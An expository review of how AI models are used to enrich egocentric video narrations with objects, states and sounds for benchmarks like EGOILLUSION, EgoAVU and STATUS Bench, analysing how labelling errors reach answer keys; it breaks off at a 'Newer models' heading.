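# Machine-enriched video narrations and the validity of benchmarks built on them

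## Video narrations and what they leave out

Egocentric video is recorded from the wearer's point of view, usually with a head-mounted camera. Researchers use it to test whether AI models can tell what a person did during everyday activities, in what order and with which objects, and what else could be seen or heard at the time. Such a test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions about a fixed set of videos, with an answer key, or ground truth, that lists the answers that count as correct. Many of these benchmarks start from narrations, short timestamped sentences in which a person records what the camera wearer does. There are millions of narrations, but they cover only part of what a video shows. In several recent benchmarks, an AI model fills in the rest, and its mistakes can end up in the answer key.

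*MM-Ego* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prints the whole narration of a 30-second video of someone cooking rice. In its six sentences, the camera wearer closes a tap, presses the buttons on a rice cooker, opens it, stirs the rice, closes the cooker and presses the buttons again. A benchmark maker might well want to ask what the wearer stirred the rice with, but the narration leaves that out. The team gave the six sentences to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and told it to write questions whose answers it was sure of. GPT-4o wrote "What did I use to stir the rice?" and answered "I stirred the rice." When the team added 32 frames from the video, GPT-4o wrote the same question and answered that it was a spoon.

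The second answer could go into an answer key, but it may be false. The six sentences fit both a spoon and the flat paddle that comes with many rice cookers. The printed prompt told GPT-4o to work "based solely on the video narrations", so the spoon came either from the frames or from the model's general knowledge of how people stir rice. Someone would have to look at the clip to tell which tool the wearer used. If it was a paddle, the spoon is a label error, meaning an entry in the answer key that contradicts the video.

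### How Ego4D's narrators worked

Ego4D, a dataset that Facebook and 13 universities assembled over two years, has the largest collection of narrations. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,670 hours of daily-life video from 931 camera wearers in nine countries. All of the video went through the same narration procedure before any other labelling began.

The team divided the video into clips of at most five minutes and gave each clip to two annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator first watched the whole clip and wrote a summary of one to three sentences about the overall activity and setting. The annotator then watched it again, pausing whenever something happened to mark the time and type a short description. The team told annotators to pretend they were on the phone to a friend who could not see the video, and to describe everything that was happening.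 Typical descriptions are "#C opens the washing-machine" and "#C picks up the detergent". #C stands for the camera wearer, and other letters stand for other people in the scene.

Crowd workers at two sites in Africa, rather than the camera wearers, narrated the videos, and Grauman and colleagues warn that the wording will lean towards local usage. Two people narrated each clip to improve coverage and guard against mistakes. Nobody reconciled the two versions because, according to a footnote, the narrations "do not serve as ground truth for any benchmark".

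The Ego4D team used the narrations as an index, to list actions and objects, sort videos by content and find the stretches worth labelling. When the team needed an answer key, it sent people back to the footage. For one of its tasks, annotators watched clips of 8 or 20 minutes, wrote questions about them and marked the stretch of video from which a viewer could deduce the answer. The available question templates included where an object is, how many there are and what state it is in. Later benchmark makers have built answer keys from the narrations themselves, which the Ego4D team did not design for that purpose.

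### Why the background is missing

On average, a narration sentence has 7.4 words, and a minute of video has 13.2 sentences, or one about every four and a half seconds. The rate varies widely, from 63.6 sentences a minute in a video of someone harvesting crops to 0.17, or about one every six minutes, in a video of someone watching television. The narrator writes very little about the television video because the wearer is doing very little, even though the room is presumably full of furniture and sound from the television.

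An annotator pauses when something happens, and each sentence covers one action or one interaction with an object. The narrations therefore mention objects mostly when the wearer does something to them. These are usually called active objects. Non-active objects are visible but nobody handles them, so they rarely cause an annotator to pause. A few are mentioned as the place where the wearer puts something else, like the table in "#c c places plastic models kit on the table".

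Narrations capture object states, the physical condition of things, a little better. If the wearer opens a washing machine, a reader can infer that it stays open until someone shuts it. But the narration leaves out how full the detergent bottle is, or whether a lamp in the corner is on, unless the wearer changes it. Some information about states is also lost afterwards. To build its verb and noun lists, the Ego4D team reduced 1,772 verbs to 115 classes and 4,336 nouns to 478, merging "cut", "chop" and "slice" into one verb and turning "piece of cheese" into "cheese".

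The instructions steer annotators towards what the wearer does rather than background sounds such as the hum of a fridge. Also, only 2,535 of the 3,670 hours of video have audio.

People who build on these narrations describe the same gap. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) write in *EgoAVU* that the narrations lean towards interactions between people and objects, lack both the wider surroundings and the variety of sounds, and are the main source of text for egocentric datasets and benchmarks. Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), with the same first author, had noted in *EGOILLUSION* that narrations often omit non-active objects and typically lack environmental sounds. Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025), a separate group at Google, observe in *Omnia de EgoTempo* that a narration "focuses on user interactions but lacks background details".

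For many questions the gap does no harm. The six sentences are enough to tell a benchmark maker what the wearer did after opening the rice cooker. But the gap matters for questions about things that are absent, which hallucination tests depend on. Seth, Tyagi and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a coherent but inaccurate response, one that departs from what the video shows. To provoke one, they change a question such as "Where did the person leave their keys?" to "Why did the person leave their hat?" for a video with no hat in it. A good model should object to the premise, but the answer key is right only if no hat appears in any frame. A narration that mentions no hat cannot establish this, because there may have been a hat that nobody touched.

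### Three jobs for a model

What the benchmark maker needs, then, is a list of everything visible and audible, and the obvious tool for producing one is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. (Many papers write "multimodal large language model", especially when the model also accepts sound.) Models of this sort now do three different jobs in a benchmark:

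- An annotator model supplies material for the labels, the questions or the answer key. The word "annotator" alone still means a person.
- A tested model takes the test, and the benchmark reports its score.
- A judge model decides whether a free-text answer counts as correct. Yes/no answers do not need one, because a simple program can match them. Open answers do, since "a ladle" and "a big soup spoon" may deserve the same mark.

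One model can do several of these jobs. In EGOILLUSION, GPT-4o does all three: it lists the objects visible in the videos, takes the test as one of ten models, and judges open-ended answers, with Google's Gemini-Pro as a second judge to reduce bias. Plizzari and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write their questions and answers and also as a judge, so for fairness they tested a related model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in its place.

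### What hand labelling takes

People can label much of the missing material themselves. For *HD-EPIC*, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) recruited nine participants who recorded everything they did in their own kitchens for at least three days. Together they produced 41.3 hours of video. They then narrated their own footage, explaining what they did, how they did it and why. They used 3.8 times as many words per minute as Ego4D's narrators.

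Annotators also marked the start and end of 59,454 actions and labelled 50,968 sounds in 44 classes, such as "rustle" and "running water". They tracked some 20,000 object movements, drawing a box around the object at the start and end of each. The team built a 3D model of every kitchen, including its cupboards, drawers, shelves and large appliances, and linked the objects' positions to the model. The labels also cover recipe steps, the weights and nutritional values of ingredients, and when a wearer looked at an object before reaching for it.

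Perrett and colleagues report a density of 263 annotations per minute, but by their own breakdown, software extracted about 123 of these (verbs, nouns, hands and clauses) from the narrations. Of the remaining 140 or so, 62 concern the movement of objects and 21 are sounds. Ego4D's narrators, for comparison, wrote 13 sentences a minute.

Each participant spent about 50 hours, on average, to produce 4.6 hours of video, or roughly eleven hours of work for each hour of footage. That includes recording, reviewing, narrating and keeping the food diary, but not the work of the hired annotators, at least three of whom had to agree on when each action began and ended. Ego4D has almost ninety times as much video in total, and its labels took more than 250,000 hours of annotator effort even though they are far sparser.

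HD-EPIC also used machine-learning models. Speech-recognition models transcribed the spoken narrations, and people checked the results. A segmentation model, SAM 2, proposed outlines of objects, and annotators corrected 74% of them. ChatGPT suggested recipe names as wrong answers for some multiple-choice questions, and the team edited its suggestions. The team also tried using language models to extract nouns and verbs from the narrations, but stopped because hallucination was a major problem. The labelling tracks only objects that move. A jar that sits on the counter for three days gets no track, so someone would still have to go back to the video to find out whether the kitchen contains such a jar.

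### Two ways to avoid the cost

Alternatively, a language model can write questions from the narrations alone, without the video. EgoSchema, a 2023 benchmark, has about 5,000 questions produced this way from Ego4D, and the benchmark that accompanies *MM-Ego* has about 7,000. Perrett and colleagues concede that the method is efficient, but criticise it as "limited to these short narrations". A question based on a sentence about stirring rice may have an accurate answer, but it can only be about what the narrator chose to write down.

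Ye and colleagues considered letting a model see the video but decided against it. They argue that the labels could be no better than the labelling model's understanding of egocentric video, that using frames is slower and more expensive, and that hallucinations are hard to check for across a large collection. They also believe that the human sentences already contain the essential visual information, but their own example counts against this, since the narration did not mention the spoon. Their concern about checking for hallucinations is much harder to dismiss, and the spoon illustrates that problem too.

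Other benchmark makers have accepted that risk to ask broader questions. Plizzari and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro "to reduce data collection effort" and to supply the background that narrations lack, then reviewed the questions by hand. *EgoOmniWorld* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) extends the practice to a larger scale, using videos from both Ego4D and HD-EPIC and treating the narrations as "temporal anchors rather than substitutes for evidence". Its automated pipeline attaches object properties, room layout, speech and sounds to each action and produces 24,166 groups of questions, of which people review a random subset. Training data can be produced without a human narrator. In *EgoCaptioner* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the setting, the objects and their changes of state directly from the footage, and a different model, Seed2.1 pro, reviews and corrects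 the draft.

EGOILLUSION keeps the human narration and uses GPT-4o to add non-active objects to it and an audio model to add sounds. This process, called enrichment, adds machine-inferred details to sentences a person wrote.

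## How a model adds objects, states and sounds to a narration

EGOILLUSION has 8,000 questions on about 1,400 videos. Five graduate students wrote the questions with access to the videos, the enriched narrations and a set of guidelines. A mistake in an enriched narration can therefore reach the answer key if the question writer does not notice it.

### The steps in EGOILLUSION

Seth and colleagues took most of their videos from Ego4D and from Ego4D-HCap, which adds summaries of longer stretches to Ego4D's narrations. They kept videos with varied activity, such as someone preparing ingredients, cooking and serving the meal, and dropped those in which little happens, such as several minutes of stirring a pot. They also favoured scenes with partly hidden objects because these are harder for the tested models. Such scenes are also harder for the annotator model, which has to name the same objects.

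A video enters the pipeline as a series of short clips in time order, each with its narration, plus a description of the whole video. Six steps follow:

1. The pipeline goes through the narration and lists the objects that the wearer interacts with. This list is O_I.
2. GPT-4o receives key frames, which are still images sampled from each clip, and lists all the objects visible in them. This list is O_V.
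3. Subtracting one list from the other leaves the non-active objects: O_S = O_V − O_I.
4. Qwen2-Audio, a model from Alibaba that takes sound and text, names the sounds on each clip's soundtrack.
5. The pipeline adds the non-active objects and the sounds to the narration.
6. People filter the result to correct errors in the descriptions of background objects and sounds.

GPT-4o gets only the sampled frames, so it leaves out any object that appears only between two of them. Seth and colleagues do not report how many frames they sampled or how they worded the prompt.

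The subtraction also removes from O_S any object that both the narrator and GPT-4o named, so each remaining entry has only GPT-4o's output to support it. If GPT-4o lists a toaster in a kitchen that has none, the subtraction cannot remove it, because no narrator will have mentioned it. The toaster stays on the list of non-active objects unless the people who filter the result, or the question writers after them, remove it.

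### One kitchen clip

Take an invented clip in which someone washes up. The narrator wrote "#C picks up the cup", "#C turns on the tap", "#C rinses the cup" and "#C turns off the tap". The pipeline then produces these lists:

- O_I = {cup, tap}
- O_V = {cup, tap, sink, kettle, sponge, microwave}
- O_S = {sink, kettle, sponge, microwave}

Qwen2-Audio labels the sounds as running water and a radio. The enriched version of the third sentence might read: "The camera wearer rinses the cup. Water is running and a radio is playing. A sink, a kettle, a sponge and a microwave are in view, but the wearer does not touch them." If all of this is true, a question writer can now ask about the kettle or the radio.

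If GPT-4o writes "mug" where the narrator wrote "cup", O_V contains a mug and no cup. O_I contains no mug, so the subtraction leaves the mug in O_S. The enriched narration then has a cup that the wearer rinses and a mug that nobody touches, although the kitchen contains only one vessel. Because some EGOILLUSION questions swap a handled object for a non-active one, the benchmark could include "Did the person rinse the mug?" with "no" as the listed answer. A person who compares the text with the video may well notice the problem, but a program that compares words will not, and Seth and colleagues describe no step that matches synonyms.

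The opposite mistake is also possible, because a plain noun doesn't distinguish between two objects of the same kind. If a second cup stands on the draining board, GPT-4o may write "cup" for both. The subtraction then removes the word, and the untouched cup is missing from the enriched narration.

Narrators also leave out things that the wearer handles, such as the tool in Ye and colleagues' rice-cooker video. If GPT-4o listed a spoon there, EGOILLUSION's subtraction would classify the spoon as non-active even though the wearer was holding it. Both the narration and GPT-4o's list would be accurate, and the error would come from treating "not mentioned" as "not handled".

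Whether an object counts as non-active also depends on how much of the narration O_I covers. Suppose the wearer rinses the cup while the kettle stands untouched, then fills the kettle two minutes later. If the pipeline makes one list of handled objects for the whole video, the kettle never counts as non-active, even in the clip where nobody touches it. If it makes a new list for each clip, the kettle is non-active in the first clip and active in the later one. The notation in EGOILLUSION has a single O_I for the video, which suggests one list per video, but GPT-4o's frames come from individual clips and the narrations are also enriched clip by clip.

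### Handled objects and physical states

The caption to EGOILLUSION's pipeline diagram describes GPT-4o as inferring "active/inactive object states". The word "states" is easy to misread, because the subtraction shows only whether the wearer handles an object, not its physical condition. The kettle in the example is non-active whether it is full or empty, on or off, and none of the six steps records these conditions.

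According to an appendix, however, vision-language models labelled all "static (non-moving) objects". Being static is a third property. A tap is active when the wearer turns it, even though it stays in place, and a cat walking across the kitchen is non-active if nobody touches it.

EGOILLUSION has 1,000 questions about changes of state, but under its guidelines they come from the order of the narrated actions, for example whether someone put down a blender jar after taking it. The enriched part of the narration depends on whether GPT-4o names the right objects. Its ability to tell an open door from a closed one matters much more in datasets that ask a model for physical states.

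### The same subtraction inside a prompt

The *EgoAVU* dataset relies more on models, and Seth and colleagues publish their prompts. They collect three machine-written captions for each clip. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, receives the centre frame and the instruction "Identify all the objects visible in the image". Qwen2.5-Omni, which also accepts sound, describes the video frames without the audio and then the audio without the frames.

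The team uses the resulting text to choose videos. It calculates the share of different words in a moving window of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and drops the quarter of the videos with the least varied text. A video of someone playing the piano throughout scored 0.06, below the cut-off of 0.3. The filter removes monotonous videos, but a caption that names objects not in the video makes the video look more varied than it is.

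A language model then combines the three captions with the human narration in a "multi-modal context graph", a structured record with separate lists of objects the wearer handles, background objects, and sounds with their sources. The model fills the background list with every object in the image caption that is not on the list of handled objects. This is the same subtraction that EGOILLUSION uses. Unlike a comparison of words, a language model may recognise that a cup and a mug are the same thing, but the prompt contains no instruction to check for this.

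For each sound, the model must search the narration and the video caption for text that describes the sound's cause. If it finds none, it should classify the sound as background. But a later note in the same prompt cites an example in which the model should omit a giggle because no text explained it. An unexplained sound could therefore be classified as background or omitted. The model must also ignore breathing and any "faint hum", so the hum of a fridge is left out of the record even if Qwen2.5-Omni reports it.

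One printed record comes from a kitchen much like the invented one. It lists a sink, a tap and a door as handled objects, and oranges, a sponge, a red chair, a microwave and cabinets as background objects. It pairs each handled object with the narration sentence that supports it. The sentence for the sink is "#C C rinses both hands", which does not mention a sink. The inference is reasonable, but the instructions asked only for objects that the narration describes the person as touching or using. The record also lists the sound of a door "opening and closing", with a sentence in which the wearer only opens it.

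In another example, a guess becomes a fact. In a clip of a woman putting plates away, the audio caption mentions a thud "which could be a pot being set down or something similar". In the finished narration, the woman sets the plates on a cabinet, "producing a thud sound". The model attributed the thud to a suitable action in the text. That may be the right cause, but the model matched the two by wording alone. It had neither the audio nor the video, so it could not check whether they happened at the same moment.

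In a manual check of 200 clips, 21 of the narrations written from the context graph contained errors, compared with 82 of those written directly from the captions. The final narrations are used to build both a training set, EgoAVU-Instruct, and a test, EgoAVU-Bench. People checked the test's 3,000 questions by hand. The graph has no field for physical states, so a state can enter only through an action such as "turns on tap" or through the wording of a caption.

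### States from video frames

In slightly earlier work on physical states, Nguyen, Bi and colleagues (*OSCaR*, 2024) used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, to describe objects and how they change. To find suitable clips in EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person cooking videos, they sorted the verbs in its labels into those that probably change an object's state (such as "open", "wash" and "cut"), those that might ("shake" and "flip") and those that probably do not ("take" and "put"). They added Ego4D clips already tagged with an object that changes.

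For every clip, GPT-4V received the frames, the start and end of the event, and a short human description such as "washing tray". Nguyen and colleagues found that its captions were often ambiguous without this help. Because the human description already identifies the relevant object and what the person is doing to it, GPT-4V is left to describe how the tray looks before, during and after the washing.

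GPT-4V's captions were then used to create multiple-choice questions and dialogues about the video, so a wrong state in a caption could carry over into both. OSCaR's data is used for both training and testing. People checked the four captions of each of 500 test videos. Two other test sets, totaling 700 videos, contain objects or activities missing from the training data, and GPT-4V supplied the annotations for these sets.

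Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, built their training set, STATUS Train, from narrated events in Ego4D. They removed narrations that only describe an object or the camera moving, and selected by hand the verbs that indicate a change of state. For each event, they took 11 frames, one every 0.4 seconds, from two seconds before it to two seconds after. GPT-4o received the frames in order and described the state of the objects in the narration, with instructions to leave out unnecessary background details.

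If a clip shows someone opening a cabinet, GPT-4o should write "closed cabinet" for the early frames, "partially open cabinet" for the middle ones and "fully open cabinet" for the last. Seeing the frames together lets the model compare them, which makes contradictions less likely, such as a cabinet that is open, then closed, then open again within a second. But a model could write the same three descriptions from the narration alone. If the wearer opened the door only a crack, a model that relied on the narration would still write "fully open". Consistent descriptions are therefore weak evidence that the model examined the frames closely.

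The team formed 4.3 million pairs of these frames in which the two descriptions differ, and GPT-4o also described the change. With two states and one change per pair, this makes 13 million descriptions, all for training. The test, STATUS Bench, has 404 pairs of frames from other Ego4D videos, and experts, not GPT-4o, chose and described every pair. Ukai and colleagues explain that they made the test by hand because current models still struggle with small differences in state.

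### States from text

A language model can infer many object states from text alone. If someone cracks an egg and whisks it, the egg is no longer intact but is still raw. *Learning Multiple Object States from Actions via Large Language Models* (Tateno, Yagi and colleagues, 2024) builds on this kind of reasoning, using instructional videos from YouTube in which the narration is a transcript of what the presenter says.

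GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, processes the transcript in three stages. It first lists the actions in each block of ten sentences. It then writes a running description of the object, starting from "unknown" and updating it after every action. Finally, it labels each of about ten possible states "Yes", "No" or "ambiguous", according to whether the state applies at that moment.

GPT-3.5 can give the third answer, "ambiguous", when the text does not settle whether the apple is peeled, and training then ignores that label. EGOILLUSION's lists have no such option, so an object is either present or absent. A benchmark maker could drop questions that get an "ambiguous" answer or send them to a person. Tateno and colleagues needed complete training data, so they later filled the gaps with predictions from models trained on the labels they had.

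They also defined each state in advance. An apple is "cut" if it is in two or three pieces and "sliced" if the pieces are thin. It stops being "peeled" once someone slices, grates or cooks it. An egg is "raw" until someone heats it, even if it has been whisked. Without these definitions, two careful labellers could disagree about the same apple.

Speech and picture often do not line up, since a presenter may talk about slicing before picking up the knife. LLaVA, a vision-language model, therefore matches each frame to an action and checks whether the inferred description is true of the frame. Frames that fail this check get no label, and 74% of the frames ended up with labels. In a typical failure, the narration is unclear, so GPT-3.5 extracts the wrong action and then the wrong state. The team considered using a vision-language model to supply missing actions, but warned that it might invent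 some. The machine labels are used only for training, and the test consists of 61 videos that people labelled.

Zameni, Shen and Elhamifar (2025), in *MOSCATO*, extended the approach to several objects at once in egocentric cooking videos. They started from action labels such as "cut bun in half", which existing datasets already had. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. GPT-4o receives an action label, along with the earlier actions and states, and describes what the action does to each object involved.
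2. It shortens the descriptions to words or phrases such as "chopped" or "on plate". A clustering program then groups names with similar meanings.
3. GPT-4o checks for states that it has forgotten. Chopped vegetables are still chopped after someone puts them on a bun, but the model may by then mention only the bun.
4. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, finds the moment at which the states change.
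5. An object detector finds the frames in which each object is visible, and only those frames keep their labels.

The clustering in the second stage merges different names for the same thing, such as "cup" and "mug", an example Zameni and colleagues give. The program turns each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups names with similar numbers. Too many groups would leave "cup" and "mug" separate, while too few would give different things the same name. Zameni and colleagues also give "chopped" and "cut" as a pair to merge, whereas Tateno and colleagues deliberately distinguished an apple in two or three pieces from one in thin slices. Whether merging two names removes an error or loses a distinction depends on what someone later wants to find out.

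To find the moment of change, the pipeline first sets aside the states that an object has both before and after the action. If a bun is on a plate throughout, "on plate" cannot help, but "whole" and "halved" can. For each of the K objects in the action, A_i(t) is the average similarity between frame t and the remaining after-states, and B_i(t) is the same for the before-states. The pipeline then calculates

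score(t) = (1/K) × Σ A_i(t) / B_i(t)

and takes the frame at which the score rises most sharply. All frames before it get the old states, and all frames after it get the new ones. This assumes that every object in the action changes at the same instant. Zameni and colleagues call this an approximation, but report that it worked better than looking for a separate moment for each object.

The resulting labels are again used only for training. For the test, people labelled 111 videos by hand, but they chose the states from a list that GPT-4o and the clustering program had produced. If the list has no entry for "half full", annotators cannot record that a cup is half full. A model can thus influence a hand-labelled test by supplying the list of states, even if it labels none of the videos.

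Labelling errors have different effects in training and testing. If some of the cabinets in STATUS Train have the wrong label, a model trained on them will learn a little less well, and a sound test can reveal it. A wrong entry in an answer key penalises models that answer correctly, and the error can't be detected from the score alone. The answer keys used by STATUS Train, MOSCATO, and Tateno and colleagues contain no machine labels, apart from MOSCATO's list of states. EGOILLUSION, EgoAVU and OSCaR also use machine output in their tests, with people checking some or all of it.

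### Rules against guessing

Several 2026 projects use rules meant to stop models from filling gaps with what is usually true. In EgoAVU, the prompt for the context graph describes the model as "an evidence extractor, not an open-world reasoner". Each sound in the output needs a source and a separate field stating whether the evidence came from the human narration or the video caption.

Tateno and colleagues required evidence before these projects did. In 2024, they had GPT-3.5 copy the exact transcript sentence behind every action. A program can easily check that the sentence is in the transcript, but it is harder to check that the sentence supports the claim, as the sink in EgoAVU's printed record shows.

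Chen and colleagues annotate each question in *EgoOmniWorld* with the video, the events, the time interval, a description of the evidence, and whether the answer requires sight, hearing or both. Their pipeline records a goal only if speech, context or later events support it. If someone walks towards a fridge and nothing reveals why, the pipeline leaves the goal blank. Earlier questions and answers can influence how a new question is worded, but they never count as evidence for its answer.

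The pipeline may also repair faulty questions. The editing model can make an answer less specific, correct a reference or reject the question, but it cannot add a fact that is missing from the evidence. It also cannot use phrases such as "therefore realized" to assert a connection that the evidence doesn't show. Another model call then checks the repaired question against the evidence without access to the editing model's reasons, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the check.

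EgoOmniWorld's pipeline treats two sightings as the same object only if it can establish this reliably, and a similar name is not enough. In the kitchen example, two cups on a draining board can therefore keep separate records. However, one vessel may also keep two records, as a cup and as a mug, if the pipeline cannot match them reliably. MOSCATO's clustering tends instead to combine separate objects, because it merges names without checking whether they refer to one object or two.

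In *AffectWorld*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate what a clip shows from how it is interpreted. Their benchmark tests whether video-generating models can predict how people's emotions affect what happens next. It uses short everyday clips from Douyin and TikTok and has no human narrations. Its labels raise a similar problem, though, because a model labelling a frown may add a reason that the clip doesn't show.

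Song and colleagues divide the work between two models. Qwen-3.8-Max describes only what is visible, such as posture, gaze and the position of objects, and marks when each phase begins. It must not infer emotions, intentions or causes, and its forbidden words include "because", "decides", "wants" and "disappointed". If an object vanishes between two shots, the model should report the inconsistency rather than supply a plausible missing step. GPT-5.6-sol then infers the emotion, the likely actions and the changes that should follow from this description. Its output defines what the tested models have to get right. Song and colleagues argue that reviewers can check the two stages separately by comparing the description with the video and the inferences with the description.

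This makes errors easier to trace but does not prevent errors of perception. "She puts down the knife" contains no forbidden word, but it would be false if she was holding a spoon. EgoAVU has the same weakness. If Qwen2.5-VL names a sponge that is not in the frame, the next model, which works from the caption, follows its instructions correctly when it lists the sponge. Such rules limit what a model may add to a description, but someone still has to compare the description with the video.

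The designs differ mainly in what the model receives and in what happens to its output:

| Work | Input | Model | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGOILLUSION (Seth and colleagues) | Narrations, key frames, soundtrack | GPT-4o, Qwen2-Audio | Non-active objects and sounds | Testing |
| EgoAVU (Seth and colleagues) | Narrations, centre frame, video, soundtrack | Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2.5-Omni, then a language model | Handled objects, background objects, sounds with sources | Training and testing |
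| OSCaR (Nguyen and colleagues) | Frames, start and end of the event, short human description | GPT-4V | Descriptions of states and changes, questions, dialogues | Training and testing |
| STATUS Train (Ukai and colleagues) | Narrations, 11 frames in order | GPT-4o | 4.3 million pairs of frames with states and changes | Training |
| Learning Multiple Object States from Actions (Tateno and colleagues) | Transcripts, then frames for alignment | GPT-3.5, LLaVA | States marked yes, no or ambiguous | Training |
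| MOSCATO (Zameni and colleagues) | Action labels, then frames for timing | GPT-4o, CLIP, an object detector | States of several objects in each frame | Training; the list of states also shapes the test |
| EgoOmniWorld (Chen and colleagues) | Video, sound, narrations as time markers | Automated pipeline in four stages | Questions and answers with attached evidence | Training and testing |
| AffectWorld (Song and colleagues) | Short everyday clips | Qwen-3.8-Max, GPT-5.6-sol | Visible facts, then emotions, actions and expected changes | Testing |

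## How accurately models name objects and states

An enriched narration can name something that isn't in the video or leave out something that is. Precision and recall measure these two kinds of mistake separately.

### Precision and recall

Take the invented washing-up clip again. Suppose a person goes through the frames and finds eight objects: a cup, a tap, a sink, a kettle, a sponge, a microwave, a bin and a tea towel. GPT-4o lists six: a cup, a tap, a sink, a kettle, a sponge and a toaster. Precision is the share of the listed objects that are really there, here 5 out of 6, or 83%. Recall is the share of the objects really there that appear on the list, here 5 out of 8, or about 63%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

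F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.71. A perfect list scores 1.

EGOILLUSION uses only part of such a list. Its pipeline removes the cup and the tap, which the narrator mentioned, and keeps the sink, the kettle, the sponge and the toaster. Precision drops to 3 out of 4. Recall also drops, because the list now has only three of the six objects that nobody touched. Precision will fall whenever GPT-4o's full list contains a mistake, because the subtraction removes confirmed entries and keeps the mistakes. A good score for the full list would therefore overstate the accuracy of the part that reaches the question writers.

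Low precision leads to questions about objects that aren't in the video, such as a toaster. Low recall matters more when a question writer needs an object that is absent. The list above has no microwave, so a writer who relied on it might ask why the person opened the microwave and expect a good model to object that there isn't one, even if the video shows one.

### What STATUS Bench found

STATUS Bench gives a clean measurement of how well GPT-4o recognises physical states, because GPT-4o had no part in making the test. Each of its 404 pairs of Ego4D frames shows an object in two states, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. Ukai and colleagues turned every pair into five multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

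- **State identification.** The model sees one picture and chooses between the two descriptions, then does the same for the other picture.
- **Image retrieval.** The model reads one description and chooses between the two pictures, then does the same for the other description.
- **Change identification.** The model sees both pictures and chooses the sentence that describes the change.

Under ordinary scoring, every question has two options, so guessing gives 50%. Under strict scoring, a model gets credit for state identification or image retrieval only if both answers about a pair are right, and the question about the change has four options instead of two. Guessing then gives 25% on each task. The joint score requires all five answers to be right, and the chance of guessing them all is 0.5⁴ × 0.25, or 1.56%.

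| Model | Ordinary average (%) | Both states right (%) | Both pictures right (%) | Change right, four options (%) | All five right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.68 | 32.67 | 50.50 | 45.05 | 10.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.79 | 26.73 | 31.19 | 36.39 | 6.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 57.76 | 31.19 | 15.10 | 30.94 | 1.98 |
| NVILA | 53.75 | 22.52 | 0.74 | 27.23 | 0.25 |
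| Qwen2.5-VL | 53.63 | 18.32 | 32.67 | 33.42 | 5.45 |
| InternVL2.5 | 52.93 | 30.45 | 24.26 | 20.79 | 1.24 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 50.99 | 21.04 | 20.79 | 18.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 50.45 | 25.74 | 7.92 | 27.48 | 0.25 |

Strict scoring, which requires both choices in a pair to be right, reveals models that make little use of the pictures. NVILA chose the right picture 50.25% of the time under ordinary scoring, but it got both choices right for only 3 of the 404 pairs. It was evidently giving the same letter twice, since a model that always answers "B" scores 50% under ordinary scoring and zero under strict scoring. According to Ukai and colleagues, giving the same letter twice accounts for 92.67% of the incorrect predictions.

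GPT-4o got all five answers right for 44 pairs, or 10.89%. Because one wrong answer fails the whole pair, this score doesn't mean the model would mislabel 89% of objects. If its five answers had been independent, its accuracy on the separate questions would predict a joint score of about 9.5%, only slightly lower than the actual score. A model that could tell the two doors apart should do much better, because recognising one as slightly open settles most of the other answers.

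GPT-4o's joint score also varied with the kind of state. It was 17.39% for positional states, such as open or closed, but 5.61% for functional ones, such as on or off. It was 15.79% when the two pictures differed a lot and 3.18% when they differed slightly. An enriched narration might include details like whether a lamp is on or a door is ajar.

Some of the failure comes from how the model answers. For state identification, Ukai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL's probabilities for each letter, assigning "A" to whichever picture made "A" more probable and "B" to the other. The share of pairs with both answers right rose to 73.76%. Requiring two different letters raises the chance level from 25% to 50%, which explains part of the gain. The rest suggests that the model's probabilities reflected differences between the pictures that its original answers didn't. A pipeline that asks a model to compare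 frames may therefore get better labels than one that asks about each frame alone.

STATUS Bench is easier than annotation because the model only has to choose from descriptions that experts have written, but the experts also made it harder by looking for pairs that are nearly alike. GPT-4o's accuracy of 64.11% on single pictures is therefore a poor estimate of its accuracy in any particular dataset. It does show that someone should check GPT-4o's labels wherever small differences matter.

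### Machine labels against human judgement

Some teams have checked their annotator models' output directly, and the oldest of these checks covers GPT-4V's captions in OSCaR. Nguyen and colleagues compared two prompts on 100 samples each, asking Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to sort the captions into four classes. With the plain prompt, the workers rated 56.25% of the captions fully detailed and 16.75% generally complete with minor omissions. Another 13.25% lacked important details or contained errors, and 13.75% were incomplete, misleading or hallucinated. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered the share of fully detailed captions to 33.25%.

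With the better prompt, 27% of the captions still had a serious fault, even though GPT-4V was given a human description of what the person was doing. The two lowest classes do not separate false details from missing ones, so the figures cannot be used to calculate precision or recall.

The pseudo-labels (machine labels used for training) in *Learning Multiple Object States from Actions* come mainly from transcripts. Tateno and colleagues labelled 55 of their training videos by hand, and the pseudo-labels scored an F1 of 0.35 against these hand labels. F1 was 0.31 without the running description of the object's earlier states, and 0.26 when LLaVA judged the frames without the transcript. These were 2023 models, and GPT-4o would probably have done better.

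MOSCATO's pipeline used GPT-4o. Zameni and colleagues ran the pipeline on their test videos, which people had already labelled, and gave it the human action labels. On a scale of 0 to 100, its F1 was 38.39 for videos from the EgoPER collection, 17.96 for CMU and 11.38 for EGTEA, whose videos are longer and include many unrelated actions.

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A label counts only if the object, state and frame are all correct. If the pipeline marks a bun as halved two seconds early, every frame in those two seconds is wrong, though a question about whether the person halved the bun would still have the right answer. GPT-4o also evidently omits many states at first. When Zameni and colleagues removed the step in which it checks for omissions, F1 on the CMU videos fell from 17.96 to 7.49.

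### Newer models

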